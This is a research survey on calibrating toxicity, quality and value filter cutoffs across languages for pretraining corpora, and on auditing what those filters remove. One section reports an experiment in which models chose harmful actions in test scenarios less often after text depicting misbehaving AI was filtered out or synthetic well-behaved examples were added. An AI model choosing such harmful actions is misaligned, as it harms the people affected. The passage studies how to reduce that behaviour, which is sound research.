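Brandizzi and colleagues report how much text each language lost, but only for all filters combined, which removed an average of 96.94% of documents. Estonian and Croatian lost disproportionately more, while Danish and English lost less. If the harm filter removed around 1% of pages or less, as the English results suggest, nearly all of these differences came from other steps. The team suggests skipping some filtering for languages with very little text, such as Irish and Maltese. Apertus did something similar with its toxicity filter.

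### Calibrating on harmless sentences

*Omnilingual MT*, a project at Meta, comes closest to calibrated cutoffs, although it used them to check translations and not to filter a corpus. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, built translation systems for more than 1,600 languages and wanted to find out whether the systems added toxicity that wasn't in the original. Their procedure used a toxicity classifier called OmniTOX and a collection of professionally written harmless sentences with versions in many languages:

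1. Score the harmless sentences and calculate the average score in each language.
2. Subtract a language's average from every score in that language.
3. For each translation, subtract the adjusted score of the original from that of the translation.
4. For each pair of languages and direction of translation, set the cutoff at the difference that 5% of the harmless translations exceed.
5. Flag a new translation if its difference exceeds the cutoff and OmniTOX also puts its probability of toxicity above 20%.

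The team applied a global cutoff to directions that had no cutoff of their own. If either language was missing from the harmless collection, they used the unadjusted scores for both. They therefore could not correct the scores in the languages with the least data, where a shift is hardest to detect.

The fifth step also has a larger effect than it appears to. When the team tested four translation systems on the harmless collection, the check flagged 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English and 0.04% to 0.07% of translations out of English, all far below 5%. The 20% minimum probably accounts for most of the difference. It is a global cutoff on the unadjusted probability, so it partly undoes the calibration. If OmniTOX gives lower probabilities in other languages than in English, the minimum would block more flags in those languages, which would fit the lower rates for translations out of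 English.

A corpus builder could borrow the basic idea and set each language's cutoff from a sample of harmless text, but the sample would have to resemble the web. Sex education pages, war reports and heated arguments are harder to recognise as harmless than carefully written sentences are. A cutoff with a 5% false positive rate on carefully written sentences could therefore have a much higher rate on these kinds of text.

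OmniTOX also classifies single sentences, whereas a corpus filter keeps or removes whole documents. Suppose a filter removes any document with at least one flagged sentence. With a 5% false positive rate per sentence and independent errors, it would remove 79% of harmless documents with 30 sentences. The builder therefore needs to calibrate the score used to remove documents, and to do so on documents of typical length.

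Languages with equal false positive rates can still have very different detection rates. Alastruey and colleagues measured how well OmniTOX separates toxic from non-toxic sentences in 30 languages, using the probability that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random non-toxic one. This probability averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.664 to 0.972 across languages. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a cutoff with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 85% of toxic sentences in the best language and 15% in the worst. The true gap may be smaller, since most languages had only 137 to 245 test sentences and the extremes are partly due to chance.

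For the other 1,570 or so languages, nobody has measured the classifier's accuracy. English and Spanish supplied about 40% of its training examples, and the team warns that this may have biased it towards Western norms. A builder could calibrate the false positive rate in a new language using only harmless text, but this would not show whether the filter catches any harmful text.

### Cutoffs that don't delete text

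False positives cost less if a high score leads to something milder than deletion. Arnett and colleagues designed their classifier, Celadon, for Common Corpus, a collection with many historical texts. Public-domain text is scarce, and they worried about losing too much of it. They added up Celadon's five ratings, which gives a total between 0 and 15, and used the same cutoffs for all nine languages in their dataset, including Latin:

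- Texts with a total of 0 to 3 stay unchanged, unless the total comes from a single rating of 3.
- Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a single rating of 3, get a content warning written by a language model.
- Texts with a total of 7 or more go to a language model that rewrites them without the toxic content.

These are global cutoffs, so they depend on the ratings meaning the same thing in every language. Arnett and colleagues compared the ratings with human judgments on only 15 passages, far too few to detect a shift in any of the nine languages. But a mistake does less damage here than in an ordinary filter, because if a harmless text scores too high, the second model can classify it as harmless and return it unchanged.

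In the three-language example, a second check that restored 80% of the harmless documents removed by the first would cut B's losses from 15.9% of harmless text to 3.2%. This works only if the second model doesn't have the same shift as the first. That may not hold here, because Celadon learned from ratings by Llama 3.1, the model that also writes the warnings. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes the finished collection, reports that Celadon was the tool used to filter harmful content before release.

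*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus in which documents with a toxicity score above 3 are kept in a separate subset. Pretraining uses only the main subset, so the effect on the model is the same as if the documents had been deleted, but other researchers can inspect them and choose a different cutoff.

Some teams also set each language's cutoff by hand. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which describes a dataset for teaching models to rewrite toxic sentences, used a score cutoff of 0.5 for Russian and 0.3 for German. It used Perspective for French, with a cutoff of 0.25, because the other classifier didn't support the language. Such cutoffs can correct for a shift in scores between languages, but nobody can tell whether they do without a stated target, such as an error rate.

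### Filters for values and depictions of AI

A value filter can also target attitudes or ideas that aren't toxic. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI systems. The filter removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It was a blocklist, so it had no score or cutoff. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents, which came from DCLM and were all in English.

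The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and had them choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios. On one set of questions, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a second set, the rates were 40% and 22%. Another model, trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, chose the harmful action only 9% and 6% of the time. Adding the filter to this approach made little difference.

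Adding documents avoids having to choose a cutoff, but the builder of a multilingual corpus would still have to decide how many to add in each language. The experiment doesn't show whether good examples in English would change a model's behaviour in Thai. An English blocklist would miss most discussion of AI in other languages, so it wouldn't work as a multilingual filter.

The projects that filtered or marked up pretraining text cover few languages beyond the largest European ones, and their cutoffs follow no common rule.

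| Project | Target | Languages | Cutoff | Treatment of flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | Bias and violence | Nine | Top 5% in each language | Removal |
| Brandizzi and colleagues | Adult content | Major European languages | Perplexity below 5, apparently global | Removal |
| Arnett and colleagues | Bias and violence | Nine | Global, at totals of 4 and 7 | Warning or rewriting |
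| *Tucano 2 Cool* | Toxicity | Portuguese | Score above 3 | Separate subset |
| Tice and colleagues | Depictions of AI | English | None (blocklist) | Replacement with other documents |

The tools for a broader value filter already exist. Ali and colleagues tested their method for scoring educational value in 35 languages and suggest using it for other criteria, including adult content. A builder could change the prompt so that a language model rates how documents portray AI, then train a small classifier on the ratings.

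The cutoff would then matter even more than it does for toxicity, because base rates could differ widely between languages. Suppose a builder removed 9.3% of pages, as in English, from a language where only 0.5% mention AI. At least 8.8 of every 9.3 pages removed would not mention it. A global cutoff would avoid this if scores were comparable across languages. A calibrated cutoff would also work if the builder had enough irrelevant pages to measure the false positive rate, and such pages are easy to find in any language.

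## Checking which cultures remain within each language

A per-language cutoff sets how much Portuguese or Arabic text a filter keeps, but not which countries, dialects, religions or genres that text comes from. The filter ranks all documents in a language together, so within that language the cutoff works like a global one, and groups whose documents score badly lose the largest share of their text.

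### Two countries under one cutoff

Suppose two countries share a language, with the larger supplying 80% of the documents and the smaller 20%. Quality scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both countries, but average 0 in the larger country and −0.5 in the smaller one. A builder keeps the 10% of documents in the language with the highest quality scores. The builder also considers a filter that removes the 5% with the highest harm scores, which average 0 in the larger country and 0.5 in the smaller one.

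| Filter | Cutoff | Larger country | Smaller country | Whole language | Smaller country's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality filter (documents kept) | 1.21 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 10% | 9% |
| Harm filter (documents removed) | 1.78 | 3.7% | 10.0% | 5% | 19% |

The quality filter cuts the smaller country's share of the text from 20% to 9%. The harm filter barely changes the mix, but 40% of the documents it removes come from the smaller country. A builder who checks only retention rates by language would miss both effects, because each filter keeps exactly the planned share of the language's text.

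Calibrating the cutoff for the language as a whole doesn't equalize error rates between the countries that share it. If every document in the example were harmless, the harm filter would have a false positive rate of 5% for the language, but 3.7% in one country and 10.0% in the other.

Equal retention across countries would require a separate cutoff for each one, and therefore a way to tell their documents apart. FineWeb2 has some of the necessary labels. Penedo and colleagues list Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic separately from Standard Arabic, but they have a single entry for Portuguese, with 200 million documents. The language identifier can also assign the wrong label. About 96% of the documents labelled Moroccan Arabic were not in Moroccan Arabic, so a cutoff that preserved that label's share would mostly preserve other text.

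Some Portuguese teams have built corpora for European Portuguese. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose data pipeline dropped Brazilian web addresses and calibrated FineWeb's filters for that variety. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from Portugal's web archive. Two classifiers that distinguish the varieties estimated the European share of the finished corpus at 86.4% and 82.9%. Because these estimates differ by 3.5 points, the classifiers could miss a small change caused by a cutoff, but they should detect a drop as large as the one in the example.

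### Arabic genres, dialects and scripts

The clearest figures on losses within a language come from rule-based filters for Arabic. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on an Arabic-centred model, describes 23 document-level rules and what some of them did to particular sources:

- A rule on the number of sentences removed 33.8% of a corpus of text with vowel marks, because classical passages often run on one line without closing punctuation. With adjusted settings, the filter removed 0.27%.
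- The default rules removed 12% of a corpus with parallel text in several dialects. After the team switched off nine rules, the filter kept 99.2%.
- A check for capital letters removed 22.4% of one news source. Arabic has no capitals, and the check counted only letters that do, so an acronym such as OPEC could make a whole Arabic paragraph look capitalised.

Dialect doesn't seem to have caused the second loss, since the rejected documents included drug information and scientific abstracts, which repeat phrases by design. In all three cases, the rules penalised how text was written or laid out, and the remedy was to adjust the rules for each source. A single set of cutoffs for Arabic would have left classical prose with a much lower retention rate than other genres.

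Other filters exclude dialects deliberately. Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026) wanted to adapt a model to Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, so in *AQL-Lite* they trained a classifier to recognise it and discarded everything else. This reduced their corpus from 325 billion to 275 billion tokens. An earlier rule in the same pipeline requires at least 70% of a document's characters to be Arabic. That rule would remove anything written wholly in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters and digits.

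In a test with a billion training tokens, the curated text raised the average score on four Arabic benchmarks by 3.51 points compared with raw web text. The aim was better Modern Standard Arabic, so the gain doesn't show that losing the dialects was harmless. Boukhalfa and colleagues apply their cutoffs for toxicity, hate and extremism after removing the dialects, so even perfectly calibrated harm cutoffs could not preserve any dialect text.

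### Encyclopedic style and local subjects

Quality classifiers respond to style as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to pass a filter. A recipe or a local news report may therefore score low partly because of its genre.

Genre is related to how local a text is. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) rates web documents on a six-level scale, from highly local (regional news, council notices) to completely universal (mathematics, scientific principles). Reference and educational pages made up 72.1% of the completely universal documents, and academic writing another 17.2%. The highly local documents covered a broader mix of genres, and about 26% were news and editorials. A cutoff that favours encyclopedic prose therefore probably removes local subjects at a higher rate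 than universal ones, although this is an inference from two separate findings. Strict selection for universal content also narrowed what models knew about fields such as law and regional history.

One filter can keep religious or local text that another filter with the same 10% cutoff removes. Turki and colleagues give examples from French pages. A classifier trained on other Romance languages moved a psalm from about 333 millionth place to 83 thousandth, well inside the top 10%, and lowered a report on a French sprinter by 304 million places, far outside it. A classifier trained on Nordic languages raised a page about a Paris square, with its opening hours and local history, from 328 millionth place to 8 millionth. These examples come from the pages whose ranks changed most, so they don't show how often such changes happen.

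Studies of English text give more direct evidence about whose text filters remove. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) applied a quality filter to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter favoured articles from schools in cities and in areas with more educated residents and more expensive homes. *AboutMe* (2024), which used self-descriptions on websites to identify their authors' backgrounds, found that language identifiers tend to miss English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, especially in Asia. Page length and topic didn't explain the difference.

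The second finding also matters for multilingual corpora. FineWeb used a confidence cutoff of 0.65 for English, and FineWeb2 was built from the pages below that cutoff but has no English section. A page in Indian English that scored 0.6 would therefore be in neither corpus, unless the second identifier mistook it for another language.

### Tests of regional and cultural knowledge

If filters remove a country's text, models trained on what remains should know less about that country. Sabolčec and colleagues wanted to know whether a quality classifier adapted from English would favour English-speaking cultures, so they tested models on INCLUDE, the benchmark of regional exam questions, and CulturalBench, which covers customs and daily life in different countries.

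The comparison covered three classifiers. The native baseline, from Turki and colleagues, was trained on trusted texts in many languages. The second was the multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and the third was a version of that classifier trained only on English pages. For INCLUDE, a separate one-billion-parameter model was trained for each of four languages on 30 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

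| Classifier | Chinese | Japanese | French | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native baseline | **35.8** | 34.5 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapted from FineWeb-Edu | 33.6 | **36.5** | **41.5** | 32.3 | **36.0** |
| Adapted, English pages only | 35.4 | 34.5 | 37.7 | **33.4** | 35.3 |

The averages are too close to show which classifier is best. Each language has between 419 and 551 questions, so the standard error of a single score is about two points. No classifier scored highest in every language, and the one trained only on English came first in Portuguese and last in French.

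The native baseline may have had an advantage because its trusted texts contained INCLUDE questions. But in French, these made up at most 419 of 100,000 examples, so the effect was probably small.

The team ran CulturalBench on the 8B model they had trained further on filtered text. The accuracies they report for individual countries are consistent with 59 questions about China, 53 about Japan, 25 about Brazil and 14 about France. The table shows numbers of correct answers, calculated from the accuracies and these inferred totals.

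| Classifier | China | Japan | France | Brazil | Average, all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 29 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 57.6% |
| Native baseline | 32 | 42 | 9 | 9 | 61.4% |
| Adapted from FineWeb-Edu | 34 | 38 | 8 | 10 | 61.6% |
| Adapted, English pages only | 31 | 39 | 8 | 9 | 59.3% |

The French scores of 64% and 57% differ by only one answer. The country results cover too few questions to reveal anything but a very large loss. In the overall averages, which are more informative, the adapted classifier matched the native baseline, and the version trained only on English scored about two points below both. This gap is the only sign in either test that an English-trained filter reduces cultural knowledge, and it comes from one training run.

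The filtered text also made up less than 1% of the 8B model's training, so filtering from the start could have a larger effect.

Neither table includes a model trained on unfiltered text, so these comparisons show which classifier is better but don't measure the effect of filtering itself. The team's larger experiments do provide that baseline on INCLUDE. At 1B, accuracy was 28.2% without a classifier and between 28.7% and 29.6% with one. At 8B, it was 38.0% without and between 37.8% and 38.6% with. Keeping the top 10% therefore did not measurably harm the models' regional exam knowledge.

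Because every classifier kept the top 10% of each language, the results can't show whether a global cutoff would have removed more regional knowledge.

### Regional knowledge under a looser cutoff

Turki and colleagues' experiments with different retention rates are more useful here because they changed the cutoff and kept the same classifier. The table shows INCLUDE accuracy in per cent for their multilingual classifier. The last column again gives the shift from retraining a single-language classifier on a new sample.

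| Language | Stricter cutoff | Looser cutoff | Gain | Shift from a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.2 (top 10%) | 47.3 (top 15%) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 38.9 (top 10%) | 40.4 (top 15%) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chinese | 35.4 (top 10%) | 37.8 (top 15%) | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Arabic | 28.4 (top 10%) | 30.4 (top 56%) | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The looser cutoff did better in all four languages, each time by more than scores changed with a new sample. This is consistent with strict filters discarding regional knowledge. But the gains were only 21 questions in French, 13 in Chinese, 11 in Arabic and 8 in Spanish. The Arabic models also repeated their text far more often under the stricter cutoff.

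The shift from a new sample probably understates the noise because it compares only two runs per language. Turki and colleagues trained ten French models on different selections of the top 10%, and their INCLUDE scores ranged from 40.6% to 45.8%. Changing the classifier or the random seed could therefore matter about as much as keeping 15%, although the 15% model had the highest French score.

Removing the filter did not improve INCLUDE scores. Unfiltered text scored lowest in French, Spanish and Chinese, and in Arabic it scored about the same as text filtered to the top 56%. If strict filters do remove regional knowledge, loosening the cutoff moderately looks better than removing it.

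INCLUDE also does not measure much of what people mean by culture. In one variant, Turki and colleagues trained the classifier to reject fluent pages with little lasting information, such as a French school's notices about enrolment and newspaper collections. With the multilingual classifier, INCLUDE accuracy rose by 3.6 points in French, 1.1 in Spanish and 1.3 in Chinese, but fell by 2.9 in Arabic. A model can evidently improve on regional exams even when its data filter is trained to discard everyday local writing.

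### Dialect and religion in harm scores

The evidence on harm filters is thinner and mostly about English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran a widely used toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the Standard American English tweets. Except at the extremes of the scale, every cutoff flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets.

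This gap is ambiguous in the same way as the one between German and Italian tweets, because the two groups of tweets had different content. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless and relied on another model to label their dialects. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in how much people swore or insulted one another.

A pair of sentences from the same work avoids this problem. Both describe a man pointing a gun at a woman, and only his religion changes. The classifier gave the sentence 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. Only a cutoff between these scores would treat the sentences differently, and it would remove the one about the Muslim man. One pair can't show how common such gaps are, and the test used an older model that wasn't filtering a corpus.

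The claim that harm and value filters remove more text from some countries, dialects or religions than from others within a language is therefore largely inferred from findings on quality filters and on English. The inference is reasonable because a single cutoff works the same way on any score. But quality experiments can't show how large the losses are in Arabic, Hindi or Spanish.

Value filters could also produce uneven losses even if every score is correct. Suppose a filter removes documents that disapprove of divorce, and one country's writers disapprove more often than another's. The filter will remove more of the first country's text. Separate cutoffs could equalise the losses, but the filter would then remove milder disapproval in the second country than in the first. The builder has to choose between one standard for the attitude and equal losses for the two countries, as when languages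 have different base rates of harm.

### Languages with little besides the Bible and Wikipedia

Web text in many small languages has little variety for a filter to preserve. Penedo and colleagues identified the web domains that appeared most often across low-resource languages and labelled by hand those devoted to the Bible or Wikipedia, including Wikipedia's sister projects and some missionary sites. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language–script pairs (70%), more than half of the documents come from these domains, and most of that text comes from Bible sites. Only 1,226 of the pairs have more than 100 documents.

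The language identifier often had only the Bible as clean training text for these languages, so it probably assigns lower confidence scores to chat or news written in them. If so, the confidence cutoff may have removed some everyday writing before any quality or value filter ran.

Suppose a hypothetical language has 1,000 documents, of which 800 are Bible pages, 150 are Wikipedia articles and 50 are forum and blog posts. A harm filter removes the 5% with the highest scores. If the forum and blog posts score highest, the filter deletes all 50 and leaves only the Bible pages and Wikipedia articles, yet the language's 95% retention rate still looks healthy. *Apertus* avoided this risk by not applying a toxicity filter to such languages.

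A value filter could reduce the dominance of religious text, but only by shrinking the corpus. To bring the Bible's share down from 80% to 50%, the builder would have to delete 600 of the 800 Bible pages, leaving 200 of them and the same 200 other documents as before. A cutoff cannot add news, stories or arguments that the crawl never collected, so a builder who wants a model to learn more of that culture has to find more text.

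## Choosing a cutoff and auditing what it removed

A filter can keep 95% of a language's documents and still delete all of its forum posts, so a builder has to look at the removed text as well as the retention rate. The work goes in this order:

1. Decide what the cutoffs should make equal across languages: the score, the share removed or an error rate.
2. Set trial cutoffs and tabulate what they remove by language, then by country, website and date within each language.
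3. Have native readers label samples of removed and kept documents, including some from just above and just below each cutoff.
4. Estimate the error rates from the labels.
5. Adjust the cutoffs and check them on documents that nobody has labelled yet.
6. Publish the cutoffs, the labels and the removed text.

The goal has to come first because it determines whether the same table looks good or bad. If a harm filter removes 3% of one language and 6% of another, a cutoff meant to remove the same share of each language has failed, but a calibrated cutoff may be working properly. The fifth step needs new documents because a cutoff tuned on one sample usually looks better on that sample than on the rest of the corpus.

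### Retention by country, site and topic

Once every document has a score, retention rates take very little computation. Web addresses give a rough breakdown by country, since many end in a national code such as .br or .pt. Oepen and colleagues counted these endings for each language in HPLT 3.0. The most common ending usually belonged to a country where people speak the language, while a mix of endings from neighbouring countries sometimes pointed to errors in language identification. Addresses ending in .com don't indicate a country, so this breakdown covers only part of the text.

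Breakdowns by site and date can expose problems that a language total hides. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) gave a language model tools for counting and sampling the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2. The model found a content farm of 1.4 million pages on two free hosting services, which made up 5.3% of the documents and 12.3% of the words. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the Slovak pages in one 2023 snapshot. Raising the language-confidence cutoff above 0.667, the value used for Slovak, would not have removed the farm, because its pages averaged 0.98.

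An audit by topic needs to compare each topic's share of the removed documents with its share of the whole corpus. If pages about Islam make up 4% of a language's documents and 20% of those removed, the filter removes them at five times the average rate. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the occupations of people named in flagged sentences. For Western women, the occupation that harm filters removed most was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the data. A high removal rate doesn't prove that the filter is wrong, since the pages may be more harmful, but the builder can use it to choose which pages to read.

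### Which documents to label

Random samples of the removed and kept documents show how many harmless documents the filter removed and how many harmful ones it missed. Documents close to the cutoff show whether to move it, but they are the hardest cases, so they can't be used to estimate the filter's overall error rates.

To choose a harm cutoff, the builder has to weigh keeping harmful documents against losing harmless ones. If the first error is four times as bad as the second, a document is worth removing when its chance of being harmful is above one in five. The cutoff should then come down if readers judge 40 of 100 documents just below it to be harmful, and go up if they judge only 5 of 100 just above it to be harmful.

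Readers should not know a document's score, its source or whether the filter removed it. Šuppa and colleagues hid this information from their native Slovak speaker and mixed in random documents as a control. The speaker judged 2 of the 25 control documents defective, meaning junk or not in Slovak. In six of the seven groups that the language model reported, the defect rate was between 53% and 100%. In the seventh, which the model described as a machine-translated farm, only 1 of 14 documents was defective. Without the native speaker's check, a builder might have deleted all 73,835 documents in that group.

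A random sample may contain very little text in a minority dialect, so the builder may have to collect some separately. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes tests of 16 filters on African American Language from dialogues, hip-hop lyrics, social media and ordinary web pages. Using several sources helps separate the effect of dialect from that of genre, since a quality filter might reject song lyrics in any dialect.

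### How many documents to label

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a builder needs about

n = 1.96² p (1 − p) / e²

labelled documents. For a false positive rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 750 harmless documents in each language. Halving the margin takes about 3,000. If the rate is 5%, a one-point margin takes about 1,800.

These figures assume a random sample of harmless text, which the builder needs anyway to set calibrated cutoffs. Auditing an existing filter takes fewer labels, because the false positives are all among the removed documents. Let R be the removal rate, h_r the harmless share of the removed documents and h_k the harmless share of the kept ones. The false positive rate is

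α = R h_r / ( R h_r + (1 − R) h_k )

Suppose a filter removes 5% of a language, and readers find that 40% of the removed documents (h_r) and 99% of the kept ones (h_k) are harmless. Then α, the share of harmless documents that the filter removes, is 0.02 / 0.96, or about 2.1%. Even a large error in h_r changes α only slightly, because the filter removes so few documents. Labelling about 25 removed documents would give α to within one point, and labelling 200 would give it to within about a third of a point. The builder also needs h_k, but a rough value is enough because α is not sensitive to it.

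Missed harm is much harder to measure. In this example, the filter catches 76% of harmful documents. If readers label 300 kept documents and find 3 harmful ones, the true share of harmful documents in the kept text could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the filter might be catching anywhere from 52% to 90% of them. Reading only removed text can show that a filter is too strict, but not that it is too lenient.

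### What native readers have found

In the largest audit by human readers, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers labeled up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora drawn from five multilingual datasets. They checked language and basic quality, not harm. They found no correct text in 15 of the corpora, and in 87 less than half of the text was usable. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi.

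Many of these faults had gone unnoticed because large languages dominated the averages. About 93% of the mC4 sentences were correct when Kreutzer and colleagues weighted each language by its size, but only 72% were correct when they weighted all languages equally. An audit should therefore report each language separately. Filtering the noisy parts of one dataset again with a better language identifier raised the median share of correct text from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall, the share of correct sentences kept, fell by 77.5%.

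More recent corpora have similar faults. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker of an Eastern variety of Lombard, a language of northern Italy and Switzerland, labelled 100 examples from each of several corpora. Only 12% of the HPLT 3.0 sample was usable, and much of the rest was in related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. In the CulturaX sample, 93% of the examples were boilerplate, almost all of it Wikipedia stubs written by bots. A table of dialect shares would not have shown this, and might have suggested that the corpus served Eastern speakers well, because 98% of the text used Eastern spelling.

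A large labelled sample can contain too few documents in the target language to measure a filter's recall precisely. Penedo and colleagues had native speakers label 2,000 supposed Gilaki documents to check FineWeb2's word-list filter, but only about 42 were in Gilaki. The filter kept 40 of them, so its true recall could be between 84% and 99%. For Moroccan Arabic, it kept 31 of about 35 genuine documents, so its true recall could be between 74% and 95%.

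The closest equivalent for harm filters covers only English. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm might come from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that pretraining filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text may be lower.

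The same work reports a gap that calls for a closer look. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, a list of sexual words matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The list could be matching harmless discussion of gender, or the sentences mentioning transgender people could come from pornographic pages more often. A builder has to read the removed sentences to find out which.

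Readers also disagree with one another, and margins of error don't include this. In HPLT 3.0, one Czech reader labelled 34% of texts as unnatural and another only 1%, yet the published 95% interval for Czech is 24–30%. The two students in the English audit agreed on 85% of their labels, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both chose to keep most sentences. Two readers per document are a sensible minimum for a value filter, and the builder should publish each reader's rate. Readers from different regions or religions will help more than additional readers with similar backgrounds.

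### Languages too small for their own estimates

FineWeb2 contains 1,868 language–script pairs, but most of them have too little text for a separate estimate.

| Documents in the pair | Number of pairs | Documents removed by a 5% cutoff | Practical use of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 203 | 500 or more | Separate error estimates |
| About 1,000 to 10,000 | 271 | 50 to 500 | Rough estimates, at the cost of labelling much of the corpus |
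| About 100 to 1,000 | 752 | 5 to 50 | Detecting large failures |
| 100 or fewer | 642 | 5 or fewer | Reading every document |

Only the 203 pairs in the first row, 11% of the total, can easily supply 750 harmless documents for labelling and still have most of their text left for an independent check. Smaller samples make the cutoff unreliable. If a builder sets a cutoff that 2 of 100 harmless documents exceed, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%.

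Some of FineWeb2's corpora have fewer than 20 documents. In a corpus of 20, each document is 5% of the total, so a fixed-share cutoff can only change the removal rate in steps of five percentage points. Reading all 20 documents would be quicker and more accurate than choosing a cutoff, if the builder can find someone who reads the language.

If nobody can audit what the filter removes in a language, the builder can leave that language unfiltered. This avoids false positives, which matter most where text is scarce, but it also keeps all the harmful text. A small corpus may contain more harmful text than the language's own websites do, because it also includes pages mislabelled as that language. Kreutzer and colleagues found that more than 10% of the sampled text was pornographic in 11 languages of CCAligned, a corpus of translated web pages.

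Another option is to borrow a cutoff from a related language. Penedo and colleagues borrowed programs that split text into words, using the Italian one for Neapolitan and Sicilian. That is reasonable because related languages often write words in similar ways. But score shifts may depend more on the classifier's training data than on how closely languages are related. If a classifier scored only German text too high, as Perspective seems to have done, a cutoff borrowed from German would be too lenient for Luxembourgish.

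A global cutoff needs no language-specific data, but it is least safe in languages missing from the classifier's training set, where scores are most likely to shift. Alastruey and colleagues could not test their toxicity classifier in about 1,570 such languages. In these languages, a global cutoff could remove most of a small language's text or miss nearly all of the abuse in it.

The builder can also pool labels across languages. Ten languages with 75 harmless documents each would supply the 750 needed for a one-point margin. But a pooled rate of 2% could mean 2% in every language, or 20% in one and zero in the other nine. A compromise is to average the language's own cutoff with the group's:

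t_l = ( n_l t_own + k t_group ) / ( n_l + k )

Here n_l is the number of labelled documents in the language, and k controls how much weight the group gets. With k = 100, a language with 25 labelled documents gets 20% of its cutoff from its own data, while one with 900 gets 90%. A small language with a large, real shift may end up with a cutoff too close to the group's.

For the smallest languages, leaving the text unfiltered is usually the best of these options, if someone checks the language labels and looks for obvious spam. People who don't speak the language can do some of this. For *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus of minority languages, auditors examined up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages, using clues such as language codes and contact addresses. In Kreutzer and colleagues' audit of CCAligned, non-speakers matched proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether text was correct, but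 only 66% of the time when choosing among six labels. Non-speakers would probably do even worse at recognising a subtle insult or a religious slur.

### Signs that a cutoff has failed

Several of these signs appear in the tables before anyone reads a document.

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One language keeps far less text than similar languages | A global cutoff combined with a score shift | Score translated pairs |
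| Every language loses the same share, although readers find very different amounts of harm | A fixed-share cutoff that ignores base rates | Compare the harmless share of the removed text |
| One dialect, religion or topic dominates the removed text | A classifier that reacts to a group's vocabulary, or a real difference in content | Have readers from that group label the text |
| A tiny change in the cutoff removes many more documents | Many documents with identical scores | Plot the scores near the cutoff |
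| One website or hosting service supplies much of the kept text | Spam that the filter's scores don't detect | Read a sample of its pages |
| The removal rate jumps between snapshots | A new classifier version or a change in the crawl | Rescore a fixed set of older documents |
| The average error rate is low, but small languages have no figures | An average dominated by large languages | Count errors in each language |

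### Publishing the cutoffs and the removed text

Outsiders can find some of these faults if the builder publishes enough about the filtering. Hugging Face has published FineWeb2's cutoffs and folders of removed documents, such as one for Mesopotamian Arabic. A speaker of that variety can read what the filters rejected without reprocessing the crawl.

Publishing text that a harm filter removed is risky because it may contain abuse or private information. A builder could instead release each document's URL, crawl date, score and reason for removal, so that researchers could retrieve the page from Common Crawl. The release should also include the classifier's version, the labelling guidelines and the number of documents labelled in each language.

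An audit is more useful if others can repeat it on the next crawl. Šuppa and colleagues turned each of their seven findings into a small test based on information such as web addresses and profanity counts. Together, the tests checked all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds, whereas having a language model classify every document would have cost at least $12,000. The tests detect only known patterns, however, so people still need to read documents from each new crawl to find new ones.

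### Why benchmark scores can't settle a value cutoff

With a quality filter, a builder can train a model at each cutoff and choose the one that scores best. A value filter involves a trade-off that no single score measures. Stranisci and colleagues cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text made models' output safer but lowered their benchmark scores. Choosing a cutoff by benchmarks alone would mean removing nothing, and choosing by toxic output alone might mean using the strictest cutoff, so the builder has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in abuse.

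Benchmarks are poor at detecting losses that affect only a small share of their questions. Suppose 1% of a test's questions concern one region, and a strict cutoff lowers a model's accuracy on them from 40% to 20%. The overall score falls by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs. Many languages have no suitable tests. Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests in nine relatively well-served languages and found only 84 that gave a reliable signal with small models.

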